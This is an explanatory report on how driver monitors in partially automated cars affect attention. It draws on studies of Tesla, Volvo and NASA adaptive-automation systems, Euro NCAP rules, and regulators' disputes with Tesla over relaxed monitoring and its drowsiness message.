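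Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving around these reminders as the month went on. From week one to week four, the share of time spent on activities such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger rose by nine percentage points. The share with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 points. When drivers let go again within ten seconds of a reminder, they did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by nine points while glances at the central screen fell by eight, so the added glances mostly replaced looking at the screen rather than the road. Some of those looks at the screen may have been useful, because the Model 3 shows its speed there.

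Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts. One driver had 12 and tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of them, once within two seconds. Two others had one lockout each, and both tried to switch Autopilot back on. The fourth had two and did not try. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car is not enough for some people, and that some may not have seen or understood the lockout message.

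They also regard lockouts as an effective deterrent, because the number of lockouts fell from nine to one over the month. This is weak evidence, as a change in one driver's behaviour could account for most of the fall. That driver kept getting locked out after the first time, so a single lockout did not change the behaviour, though several may have.

The study had no comparison group that drove without reminders, so it cannot show how much the drivers' behavior would have changed without them, or separate the effect of the reminders from that of getting used to a new car. Tesla's updates also took the cars through 12 software versions during the study. The reviewers could not code the driver's gaze for about a third of first-step reminders and more than half of escalated ones, for reasons including darkness and sunglasses. They watched only the seconds around reminders, so the results do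 not show whether drivers spent more of the whole trip on other things.

### Studies that seem to disagree

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) helps fill that last gap. The trial compared driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and with neither. Because the comparison includes manual driving, it does not depend on the car having given a reminder. The researchers estimated the odds that a driver had both hands off the wheel or was distracted by something that occupied the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone.

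Three groups, of ten, ten and nine people, each took part for four weeks. In the last two weeks, the odds of distraction were higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In two of the groups, they had also risen since the first two weeks, as in an earlier study by the same team. The third group was often distracted and often drove hands-free from the start. Reagan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that these drivers may have spent more time on roads where the system works well. If so, people can come to rely on automation within days, and researchers who look only for gradual change would miss it.

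A study by the American Automobile Association (AAA) suggests the same. AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* reports that attention warnings became more numerous over six to eight weeks. It also reports that drivers were less likely to use the automation in heavy traffic or bad weather, so they at least tended to rely on it in easier conditions. The rising number of warnings is harder to interpret than the rates in the Autopilot study, because people who use a system more also get more warnings.

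A much longer trial seems to contradict all this. In *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025) analysed the driving of 27 people aged 21 to 75 who used a partial automation system that was not yet on sale. Over 14 months, the participants drove 354,768 miles with the system switched on, in 5,913 trips. Its driver monitor gave escalating alerts, which the drivers obeyed quickly and at a high rate. The researchers found no evidence of habituation, in which drivers become less responsive to alerts as they get used to them.

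Length of exposure does not easily explain the difference. The average driver in this trial covered about 13,000 miles with the automation on, compared with fewer than 900 in the Autopilot study. If people gradually stop noticing alerts, the effect was more likely to appear in the longer trial.

A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. Habituation concerns how drivers respond once an alert begins, while the Autopilot and Pilot Assist studies also looked at how people behaved without one. The Autopilot drivers responded well to alerts too. Their time to put a hand back on the wheel stayed the same for four weeks, and fewer of their reminders escalated. The result from Llaneras and colleagues is good evidence that alerts keep drawing a response, but they could have found the same high compliance even if drivers were looking away more often between alerts.

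What drivers learn may also depend on the sensor. A driver can satisfy a steering sensor by nudging the wheel while reading a message, but must at least look up to satisfy a camera that tracks the eyes. Drivers monitored by a camera might therefore learn to look up briefly, which would help more than nudging the wheel, though perhaps not much more. None of these studies tested the same people with both kinds of monitor, so they cannot show how much difference the sensor makes.

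The samples are also small enough for a few drivers to affect the results. In the Autopilot study, drivers received an average of 276 reminders, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few people received far more than the rest. One person accounted for three quarters of the lockouts, and a trial with 14 different drivers might have had none, or 40. The Pilot Assist groups followed different patterns even though they used the same kind of system. Small samples are less likely to explain the increase in first-step reminders, since this result is based on thousands of events and the analysis allowed for differences between drivers.

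### Passing the check without watching the road

Researchers call this kind of unintended change behavioural adaptation. Kim (2026) quotes the standard definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which covers behaviour that follows a change to the road, the vehicle or its users but was not intended by those who made the change. Here, the designers wanted drivers to supervise the car, but drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car warned them. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which people developed an internal sense of when attention reminders would come after fairly brief use.

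Some simple arithmetic shows how a driver can comply with every reminder and still do very little of what the designers wanted. Suppose that a car gives a reminder after 30 seconds without pressure on the wheel. The driver responds to each one in 2.8 seconds, holds the wheel for 1.6 seconds and lets go again. These figures are invented, although the last two are close to averages in the Autopilot study. Then:

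share of time with hands off = (waiting time + response time) ÷ (waiting time + response time + holding time)

The driver's hands are off the wheel for 32.8 seconds in every 34.4, or 95% of the time. No reminder escalates, and the driver will score excellently on any measure of response time or compliance.

If the manufacturer cuts the waiting time to five seconds, the share falls to 83%. The driver gets about 380 reminders an hour instead of 105 and obeys all of them. A shorter wait helps, but on its own it mainly produces more reminders. A longer holding time would help more, because the driver makes contact for only 1.6 seconds per reminder.

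If the driver instead learned to touch the wheel just before each reminder was due, the reminders would stop even though the driver's hands were still off the wheel about 95% of the time. Fewer reminders can therefore mean that drivers have become more attentive or that they have learned the timing. More reminders can result from less attentive drivers, a stricter setting or a sensor that fails to register a resting hand.

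A driver can watch the road carefully with both hands in their lap, as drivers are meant to with hands-free systems, or grip the wheel while thinking about something else. The example shows only that a driver can satisfy the monitor's check without supervising the car as the check is meant to ensure. The same can happen with a camera that accepts very brief looks at the road.

This differs from deliberate evasion, in which a driver fakes supervision by feeding the sensor a false signal. Most people in the Autopilot study did put a hand on the wheel when prompted, and they may have thought they were using the system properly. Better tamper detection would make evasion harder but would not affect these drivers, because their responses were genuine.

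One way to close the gap is to make the check harder to pass without paying attention. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tried this in two driving-simulator experiments, described in NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*. At intervals the car beeped and displayed a question that drivers could answer properly only by taking in something about the road, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 mph or whether the vehicle behind was at a safe distance.

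Each experiment had 24 participants, who each took six simulated drives. They answered questions about driving on some drives, everyday questions, such as whether they had eaten breakfast, on others, and no questions on the rest. In the first experiment, participants could do other things during the drive. They took control most promptly when they had been answering questions about driving. Everyday questions also gave better results than no questions.

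That second result suggests that the questions worked only partly because of their content. Feng's explanation is that people with too little to do get bored, and any question gives them something to do. This fits the underload account of why people supervise reliable machines badly. The difference in benefit between driving questions and breakfast questions is therefore the better measure of what drivers gained from thinking about the road.

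In the second experiment, Bai and Feng offered participants money for solving anagrams on their phones. The participants' takeovers were worse in every condition, and the questions made almost no difference. So the questions helped people who were mildly distracted and had spare attention, but did little for those absorbed in another task, who needed more help.

How useful such questions would be in real cars depends on which experiment is more like ordinary driving. A message from a partner or employer can be at least as absorbing as an anagram, even though nobody pays drivers to use their phones. In the Autopilot study, drivers were using a phone, eating or otherwise occupied with both eyes and hands at some point in 46% of the periods around reminders.

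The simulator experiments also do not show what happens after a month of daily questions. Drivers might start answering "yes" without checking, much as train drivers learned to press an acknowledgement button by habit. Varying the questions and checking the answers against the car's sensors would make this harder, but it would also make the system more tiresome to use, and some people would presumably stop using it.

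### When the monitor learns the driver

In all of these studies, the driver did the learning. Autopilot did vary its sequence of warnings, and in three cases it went directly from the silent icon to the continuous tone and the slowdown. According to Mueller and colleagues, many manufacturers vary their warnings with the driver's behaviour and the road, and keep the exact rules secret. But a system can respond to present conditions this way without learning a particular driver's habits.

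Mueller and colleagues suggest going further, so that within a trip a car could take into account how often it had reminded the driver, how far each sequence of reminders had gone, what the driver did afterwards and how long ago the last reminder was. A driver who let go of the wheel straight after every reminder might get the next one sooner, with a sound from the beginning. Someone who rarely needed reminding would notice no change. The UN rule on lockouts already works like a very simple version of this, since the car must count emergency stops during a drive.

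An interval that changes with the driver's conduct is harder to learn than a fixed one, but drivers may still learn it. If a few minutes of good behaviour earned a longer interval, they could discover that and use the time for their phones. Mueller and colleagues also propose earlier reminders and faster escalation for all drivers, to leave less time for other activities. They present both ideas as hypotheses, and these trials tested neither.

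Engineers would still need a way to measure whether such a monitor worked, and the obvious measures are misleading. If they adjusted it to reduce escalated warnings, they could do so by making the first reminder easier to satisfy or by allowing more time before the sound. If they adjusted it for quick responses, they would favour reminders that a driver can dismiss with a practised nudge. The Autopilot drivers got fewer escalated warnings while doing more things unrelated to driving around each reminder. To know whether a change had made drivers more attentive, engineers would need evidence that did not come from the reminders, such as video of the whole trip or tests of how well people take over when something goes wrong.

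## How adaptive automation moves work between person and machine

In adaptive automation, the machine takes over part of the task or hands part of it back when the estimate of the operator's state changes. A warning, by contrast, prompts the operator to pay attention but leaves the division of work unchanged.

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, compares adaptive automation with two older arrangements. In static automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, the pilot switches a fixed function on or off. In adaptable automation, the pilot can also choose how much of the work to automate as conditions change. In adaptive automation, the system makes that choice, using physiological signals or facts such as the phase of flight and the pilot's performance.

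### A loop driven by brain waves

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes an early adaptive system that NASA researchers built in the 1990s to help judge whether an automated flight deck suited the abilities of the people running it. The system used the operator's brain waves to decide whether a task should be manual or automatic.

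Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages, a recording known as an electroencephalogram or EEG. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta tends to rise when a person is more aroused, while alpha and theta tend to fall as a task gets harder. The engagement index combines the three:

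engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose beta power is 10 units, alpha 6 and theta 4. The index is 10 ÷ (6 + 4), or 1.0. If the person's mind drifts and the figures become 6, 7 and 5, the index falls to 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the NASA experiment and described how the loop worked. Participants used a joystick to correct a drifting marker on a screen, a task meant to resemble part of a pilot's job. They made the corrections themselves in manual mode and watched the computer make them in automatic mode. The software averaged the index over 40 seconds, updated the average every two seconds and checked whether it was rising or falling.

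A cycle might begin with the participant watching the computer do the tracking. After a while the index starts to fall, so the software switches to manual and the participant has to take the joystick. The work raises the participant's engagement, and the index starts to rise. The software then switches back to automatic, the participant only has to watch, and the index falls again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the system counteracts each change, as a thermostat does.

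### Reversing the loop to test the index

A ratio of brain waves could easily reflect something other than engagement. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome tested this by also running the loop in reverse, with positive feedback, so that a rising index brought manual work and a falling one brought automation.

If doing the task raises the index, the system should switch modes more often under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Under positive feedback, a rise in the index leads to manual work, which raises it further, so the participant tends to stay in one mode for a long time. Under negative feedback, each mode soon reverses the change in the index that triggered it, so the system switches often and the index stays within a narrow range. If the task has no effect on the index, reversing the rule only swaps which mode follows a rise and which follows a fall, and the number of switches should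 be about the same.

The NASA team compared four candidate indices and three controls in this way, and beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta gave the clearest difference. But according to Freeman, they tested only six people and did not report how well anyone performed the task.

Freeman tested 36 students, 12 with the NASA index and 12 with each of two simpler ones. Each student did three 16-minute trials that alternated between negative and positive feedback every four minutes. With the NASA index, negative feedback produced more switches in all three trials. The other two indices showed no consistent pattern.

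Students also tracked slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error about 8% lower (11.07 against 12.03). Because of technical problems, Freeman had tracking data for only 18 of them. The improvement did not depend significantly on which index controlled the loop, although two of the three indices had failed the feedback test. A difference would have been hard to detect with six people per index, but the result is still only weak evidence that measuring engagement caused the improvement.

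The feedback test is also limited because it shows only that the index responds to the change from watching to tracking. An index that rose merely because the participant's hand was moving would also pass. Some of the brain waves also behaved unexpectedly. In automatic mode under negative feedback, beta was as high as in manual mode under positive feedback, although negative feedback should have kept it near the middle. Freeman suggested that the switching rule might be responsible, because it used the direction of the index's change and ignored its level. A very high index that had just begun to fall had the same effect as a low one that was still falling.

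### Switching only at the extremes

Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, used the level of the index instead. They recorded each person's brain waves for five minutes before the task, multiplied the index by 20, and calculated its average and standard deviation, a measure of how much it varied. They then divided the range into six bands around that person's average, and only the lowest and highest bands changed the task.

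A hypothetical participant's index has a baseline average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. While the index is between 16 and 24, the participant does an easy version of the tracking task by hand. Above 24, the computer takes over. Below 16, the participant gets a harder version. The two readings calculated earlier, 1.0 and 0.5, become 20 and 10 on this scale, so the participant gets the easy version at the first reading and the harder version at the second, when their mind is drifting.

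The wide middle range followed from an earlier experiment by Prinzel, Hadley, Freeman and Mikulka. Adaptive switching had improved performance overall, but people tracked much worse just after a switch. On closer analysis, this happened when the system switched in response to moderate engagement. Switching helped only when the workload was very low or very high.

The 2001 study tested whether people could learn to keep their own engagement steady, so that the system would need to intervene less. Eighteen students took part in three groups of six. During two 30-minute training sessions, one group saw its true engagement level and tracking error, another saw false values, and the third saw neither. A week later, all three groups did the task for 30 minutes without feedback.

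| | True feedback in training | False feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error | 2.03 | 7.77 | 6.62 |
| Error in the 30 seconds after a task allocation | 9.87 | 16.89 | 15.43 |
| Task allocations | 19 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Workload rating | 38 | 59 | 67 |
| Average engagement index | 17.0 | 24.6 | 28.9 |

An allocation is a move from one of the six levels to another, and some allocations left the task unchanged. People without true feedback had an allocation about every 45 seconds. In all three groups, tracking error just after an allocation was more than twice the average.

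The group that tracked best had the lowest average engagement index, so a higher reading is not necessarily better. The trained group differed from the others in that its index stayed close to its baseline. These students had also been given accurate information about their tracking, so they may simply have learned the task better, although the three groups did equally well in a five-minute practice just before the test. Each group had only six people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

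### Choosing what to take over

A machine could take over many of the tasks in a real job, and some are worse to lose than others. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues faced this problem at Honeywell, in work for the US military's Augmented Cognition programme (*Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System*, 2005). Their participants played soldiers in a virtual battlefield, where they had to fight, navigate and handle a stream of radio messages.

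The system used three gauges to estimate workload: the NASA engagement index, an arousal gauge based on the heartbeat, and a stress gauge that combined signals from the pupils, heart, skin and a shoulder muscle. It classed workload as high if any one gauge read high, because a gauge that works for one soldier may not work for another whose body responds differently. This rule produces more false alarms than a single gauge would. If each gauge wrongly reads high 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one does so 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

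The system offered four kinds of help:

- It could delay unimportant messages, repeat urgent ones that the soldier seemed to have missed, or present them in another form.
- A belt of vibrating units could show the soldier which way to go through unfamiliar ground.
- Software could fill in most of a request for medical evacuation, which the soldier then checked and sent.
- An automated system could share the job of looking for rare targets when the soldier's attention might be too low.

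When the software helped with the evacuation request, it sent only the most critical information, and a leader who handles the exchange personally learns more about the team's condition. Dorneich and colleagues therefore reserved this help for times when workload was so high that the soldier would probably do the job badly. They also kept the navigation belt on until the soldier reached safety, even if workload fell earlier, because switching it off halfway would have left the soldier lost.

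Help triggered by the operator's state can reportedly improve performance by 100% or more. In research with operators of uninhabited combat aircraft, who can become overloaded at critical moments, classifiers estimated the operator's state from physiological signals and the system gave help based on that estimate. Mission effectiveness rose by 67%.

Large gains like these could come from the help itself, regardless of its timing. A vibrating belt would probably help most people find their way even if it were on all the time. To find out what estimating the operator's state adds, researchers have to compare adaptive help with the same amount of help given at times unrelated to that state.

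### Most systems still only estimate

Since then, many researchers have built workload estimators, but few have used them to control anything. Vogl and colleagues searched for aviation research from 2014 to 2023 and found 2,555 records, about half of them duplicates. After screening, 133 articles remained, and only 13 of those had used adaptive automation. The others were mostly reviews, design proposals and discussions of what such systems might do.

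*A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across several fields. Of 75 studies that used machine learning to estimate workload, seven tested a system that responded to people in real time, and 64 proposed one without testing it.

Some recent tests are promising. In one, 24 people drove a simulator in which the strength of the automated steering depended on their gaze and how hard they turned the wheel. They kept their lane better and reported lower workload and more trust than with steering assistance that did not adapt. In another, eight licensed pilots flew in a virtual-reality cockpit while sensors measured blood oxygen in the brain. A system guided by a large language model used the readings to choose visual, spoken or written cues. The pilots spent more time at a suitable level of workload and completed more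 of their tasks. In a third, a system used drivers' brain waves to reallocate tasks. It kept workload moderate but improved performance only a little.

### Five objections

A reading that indicates overload in one person may be normal for another. The models in Das and colleagues' review averaged 85.6% accuracy on the people they had been trained on and 80.3% on new people. These averages come from different studies, so the real drop in accuracy could be larger or smaller. Measuring each person's baseline first, as Prinzel and colleagues did, removes some of the difference between people.

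A change of task can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a change of person. One model in the review was 95.3% accurate within a single level of difficulty, 72.2% across levels and 53.8% across tasks. This is a particular problem for adaptive automation, because every switch changes the task. A classifier has to detect overload both while the pilot is flying by hand and after the computer takes over.

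**The estimate comes late.** Suppose the invented participant's index drops suddenly from 20 to 10. Because the software averages over 40 seconds, the average falls by 0.25 a second and takes 16 seconds to reach the threshold of 16. In that time, a car at 65 mph travels about 465 metres. A ten-second average would reach the threshold in four seconds, but it would also react more to blinks and other brief disturbances. A slow loop can deal with boredom that builds up over minutes, but it is too slow to help when a car ahead brakes suddenly.

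**The system may keep switching back and forth.** Negative feedback produces switches by design, and people perform worst just after one. Prinzel's wide middle range and Honeywell's rule of leaving the navigation aid on until the job is done both reduce the number of switches. With either approach, the division of work will sometimes not match the operator's state.

**The operator may not know why the work has changed.** In interviews after the 2001 experiment, participants without true feedback said they had not known when or why the task would switch. Some had not felt disengaged when the harder version appeared. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving pilots ample warning of a handover and explaining the reason for it, but an overloaded pilot has little attention left for an explanation.

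Explanations can also teach operators how to control the system. Prinzel and colleagues point out that the loop rewards a person for producing the brain waves that make the computer take more of the work, and that people may learn to do this deliberately. In *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, Stephens, Dehais and colleagues note that such learning can also be unintentional. They propose adding a slower loop that follows the operator's engagement over a longer period and changes the strategy if it stops working. Designers of attention reminders face the same difficulty when drivers learn the timing. The problem is less worrying here if operators can produce the rewarded brain waves only by being engaged.

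**Perhaps the operator should do the switching.** A pilot knows things that no sensor measures, such as a plan to try a different approach in two minutes. Stephens and colleagues also warn that unneeded help can do harm. Vogl and colleagues reply that adaptable automation, in which pilots decide what to automate, gives them another task when they may already have too much to do. A bored pilot whose mind has wandered may not notice that it is time to take back some work.

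These are good reasons for a system to start a change, but they do not show that it should make the final decision. Vogl and colleagues themselves recommend that pilots always be able to override the automation. They mention the Apollo 11 landing, where training and manual override of automated systems averted a possible disaster. The harder case is an operator who cannot respond, or cannot do so in time.

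### Cars that do more when the driver does less

Carmakers already link the driver monitor to emergency braking and lane support, so that the car intervenes sooner when the driver is looking elsewhere. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) calls this a driver state link and says it can make a safety system more or less sensitive.

Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car can earn up to 25 points for driver monitoring, with 7.5 for warnings and 17.5 for what the car does to compensate for the driver's state.

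For distraction, most of those points go to collision warnings or automatic braking that come at least 0.2 seconds early. At 80 km/h a car covers 4.4 metres in that time. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and would otherwise hit a stationary car at 36 km/h, braking 0.2 seconds earlier reduces the impact speed to about 19 km/h.

The extra sensitivity must begin within one second of the driver looking away, well before the glance counts as a long distraction. The car can act this early because a mistake will usually go unnoticed. After a distraction, the extra sensitivity must continue for at least two seconds once the driver is attentive again. The driver cannot switch it off by hand.

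Euro NCAP's laboratories check the claim by driving towards a target with an attentive driver, repeating the approach with the driver looking away, and comparing when the car reacts. In a separate run, the driver looks away less than 1.5 seconds before the expected reaction, which shows whether the car changes its settings quickly enough.

Lane support has to prevent a distracted driver from drifting out of the lane, but it should intervene less when the driver is attentive and may suppress its interventions entirely. This spares drivers some unwanted tugs at the wheel, but it also makes it more dangerous for the monitor to wrongly class a driver as attentive, because the car can then withdraw protection the driver needs. BlueCruise misclassified a driver this way before the San Antonio crash, although the consequence there was a missing warning.

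If the driver falls asleep, the car may switch on partial automation, which normally requires an attentive driver. For a driver who does not respond at all, Euro NCAP gives points for an emergency function that keeps the car in its lane, or moves it to a safer one, and slows it to a stop or below 10 km/h. The function must begin within five seconds of the start of a distinct warning.

Tesla has gone further by letting the car steer around a hazard. Teslarati (2026), a news site about the company, reports that Tesla released Automatic Collision Evasion in September 2026 to some owners of its partial automation system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The car can turn on Full Self-Driving itself in two situations.

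One trigger is an imminent frontal collision that braking alone may not prevent. Tesla limits this response to highways, at speeds below 85 mph, when the road is dry enough and the car has detected no pedestrians or cyclists. The other trigger is a driver who seems inattentive, for example while reaching into the back seat, or who seems to have switched off the automation by accident. In a video an owner posted, the system came on just as the car was about to hit a kerb.

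The accelerator has no effect during the manoeuvre, and light pressure on the brake does not cancel it. The driver has to turn the wheel firmly to take back control. When the danger has passed, the car chimes and returns control to the driver.

These rules make sense if the driver is likely to react with a startled movement, since a light tap on the brake could otherwise end the manoeuvre halfway, but they are a problem if the driver is gently trying to correct the car's mistake. The handover afterwards is also risky. The students in the NASA experiments tracked worst just after a change, even though they were sitting at a desk with a joystick in front of them, whereas a Tesla driver may have been turned towards the back seat a few seconds earlier.

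### More work or less

When an operator disengages, the NASA loop gives the operator more to do, while these cars do more themselves. Both approaches can be right because the causes of disengagement and the amount of time involved are different.

Giving the operator more work makes sense if the operator can do it, has too little to do and has time to recover before anything dangerous happens. A pilot watching an uneventful cruise may meet all three conditions. Some clumsy manual control does little harm there and may leave the pilot better prepared for a failure an hour later. Giving more work to a driver who is reading a message as the traffic ahead stops would be reckless. The car has to act first, because the driver may not look up and understand the situation in time.

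Giving more work to a driver who is asleep or ill does not help at any speed. Aircraft designers faced this problem before carmakers did. Dorneich and colleagues describe a system that used the projected time to impact, with no sensors on the pilot's body, to infer that the pilot was incapacitated. It then pulled the aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground.

The cause of disengagement is harder to determine than the time available. Stephens and colleagues explain that people disengage when a task is too easy or so hard that they give up. The engagement index may be low in either case, but a bored operator needs more work and an overwhelmed one needs less. A system that uses the index alone could therefore make matters worse, so it also needs to know how demanding the situation is. Honeywell's system kept track of the soldier's current task for a similar reason.

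A car can also use both responses in turn. The Model 3s in the Autopilot study first did more themselves by slowing down, then left the driver with more to do by locking out automated steering. The order matters, because removing automated steering while the driver was still looking away would have been dangerous.

Tesla's description of collision evasion includes no comparable second step, apart from the return of control. A driver who is steered away from a kerb might take it as a reason to be more careful, or as evidence that the car will deal with the next mistake too. Release notes and an owner's video cannot show which reaction is more common. To find out, researchers would have to follow drivers for months and record how often they looked away before and after the car first intervened.

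## Who decides how strict the monitor is, and for whose benefit

People at the car company choose how long the car waits before it warns the driver, how loud the warning is and when a lockout begins, and they hear drivers' complaints. If enough customers object, the company can lengthen the wait in its next software update, so drivers' approval can change the monitor without any machine learning.

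Carmakers also answer to regulators, who can press for a recall, and to rating bodies such as Euro NCAP, whose stars help to sell cars. A company's reasons for changing its driver monitor's settings can help show whether the monitor serves only to keep drivers alert. Tesla's changes are fairly easy to follow because the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, talk about them in public and US regulators have been asking about them for years.

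### How Tesla tightened its checks and then relaxed them

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles, according to Digital Trends, a technology news site. In a March 2022 letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *Tesla Tells U.S. Lawmakers Autopilot Requires 'Constant Monitoring'* (2022), Tesla told US senators that both Autopilot and its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), needed the driver's constant attention. Tesla also claimed that these features helped customers drive more safely than the average American.

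NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, considering how much of the driving it did. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and allowed the car to suspend automated steering for people who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but made the changes. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving the update.

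From 2025 Tesla moved in the other direction with FSD. InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, reports that an update in May 2025 scaled back the cabin camera's eye tracking, and that some drivers had complained of too many alerts. That August, Tesla or its representatives publicly promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention", and two days later described a trend towards fewer "nags". Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, quoted both statements in an email to Tesla and asked whether the company still stood by its manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

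In December 2025, when asked whether drivers could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Nearly every US state bans texting while driving. In 2026 he claimed that version 14.3.3 of the software nags drivers less, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*.

Tesla tightened its checks under regulatory pressure from NHTSA, and it advertises fewer reminders as an improvement. The later changes do not show Tesla undoing the recall remedy, because the recall concerned Autopilot and those changes concerned FSD.

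Fewer reminders can be an improvement. In the Autopilot study by Mueller's group, about half of the first reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, and a camera that could see they were watching the road would make most of those unnecessary. But a company can also get fewer reminders by waiting longer before each one. In this invented example, two updates both halve the number of reminders per 1,000 miles:

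| Reminders per 1,000 miles | Before | After better detection | After a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| To attentive drivers | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| To inattentive drivers | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Better detection removes only false alarms, but the longer wait also removes half of the reminders that drivers needed. Customers would probably welcome both updates, and someone who likes to read messages at the wheel would prefer the longer wait. Customer satisfaction therefore doesn't show which kind of update a company has released. Musk's claim about version 14.3.3 is consistent with either kind.

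Tesla might also have a third reason. If FSD makes fewer mistakes than it used to, drivers may seem to need less reminding, and the promise to reduce "the need for driver attention" suggests this reasoning. But people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so a more reliable system may need a stricter monitor for as long as the driver remains its backup.

### Sleeping drivers and the drowsiness message

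*43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted in 2026. NBC also found 13 cases in which California drivers were fined for this kind of misuse. Some owners wore sunglasses to stop the driver-monitoring camera from tracking their eyes, and others covered it with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves. One Californian who admitted to sleeping while Full Self-Driving (FSD) drove said he did it because the system had improved.

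His explanation is a good example of complacency, but the videos cannot show how common sleeping is. People post such clips to get attention, and their number depends on how many Teslas are on the road and how many people are filming them. Clips can also mislead. The person filmed in one that InsideEVs covered told commenters that their eyes were open.

A crash in October 2026 may be a more serious case. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the 22-year-old driver told the authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on at impact.

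If his account is accurate, the monitor either missed that he was asleep or failed to act in time. Current versions of FSD can stop the car if the driver does not respond, according to Carscoops, a motoring news site. But Tesla's owner's manual says that camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. A company has to decide what the car should do when it has no estimate of the driver's state. The car could block partial automation, which would be strict and would annoy many drivers who wear sunglasses, or it could rely on a steering wheel sensor, which is an easier check to pass.

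On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary to ask whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's driver monitor with the camera obstructed or the driver in sunglasses. He also asked what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a safety defect, and requested answers by 30 September (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026).

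He also objected to a message that reportedly arrived with a software update in 2025. When a Tesla detected signs of sleepiness, it displayed "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." A similar message appeared when the car drifted in its lane. MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) says that a hacker who follows Tesla's software spotted the lane-drift message that September. Krishnamoorthi objected less to the lane-drift message, since an alert driver who drifts for a moment can still supervise the automation. FSD is only safe to use with supervision, which a drowsy driver may not be able to provide.

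NHTSA had made the same objection to Tesla a year earlier. In her email, Topka warned that the message promoted FSD to people who might be unfit to supervise it, encouraged overreliance, and implied that the car could operate safely without continuous monitoring.

Tesla introduced its drowsiness warning in October 2023. Morris (2023) reported at its launch, in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks*, that drivers could turn it off. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Cabin Camera gets an incredible new feature for added driver safety*, the warning works above about 40 mph after at least ten minutes of manual driving, and is based on yawns, blinks and the car's movement in its lane. Teslarati says the prompt advises drivers to pull over and rest "or even to activate Full Self-Driving", a more cautious description than the reported wording.

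Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that Tesla designed its monitoring to keep FSD on rather than to keep the driver awake. Electrek would prefer the car to pull over. But if a drowsiness warning comes during manual driving, the car would have to take control from someone who is still steering, and might do so because of a false alarm. A simpler alternative is to tell the driver to stop and rest, without mentioning FSD.

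Whether the message helps depends on what drivers would have done without it. Suppose a drowsy driver's risk for the rest of the trip is 10 units when steering by hand, 6 with FSD and zero after stopping. These figures are invented, and the one for FSD may be far too low or too high. Suppose also that the message persuades 100 drivers to switch on FSD. If all of them would otherwise have kept steering by hand, it cuts total risk by 400 units. If half would have stopped, it adds 300 units of risk for them and cuts only 200 for the other half. With these numbers, the message does more harm than good if more than 40% of the drivers it persuades would otherwise have stopped.

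The message could be bad advice even for drowsy drivers who would never have stopped, because they may be more dangerous with FSD than without it. Charlie Klauer of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute told *WIRED*, in a warning quoted by Futurism, that taking tasks away from tired people "could actually backfire". Steering gives a tired driver something to do, and research on underload suggests that merely watching the car steer would make it harder to stay awake.

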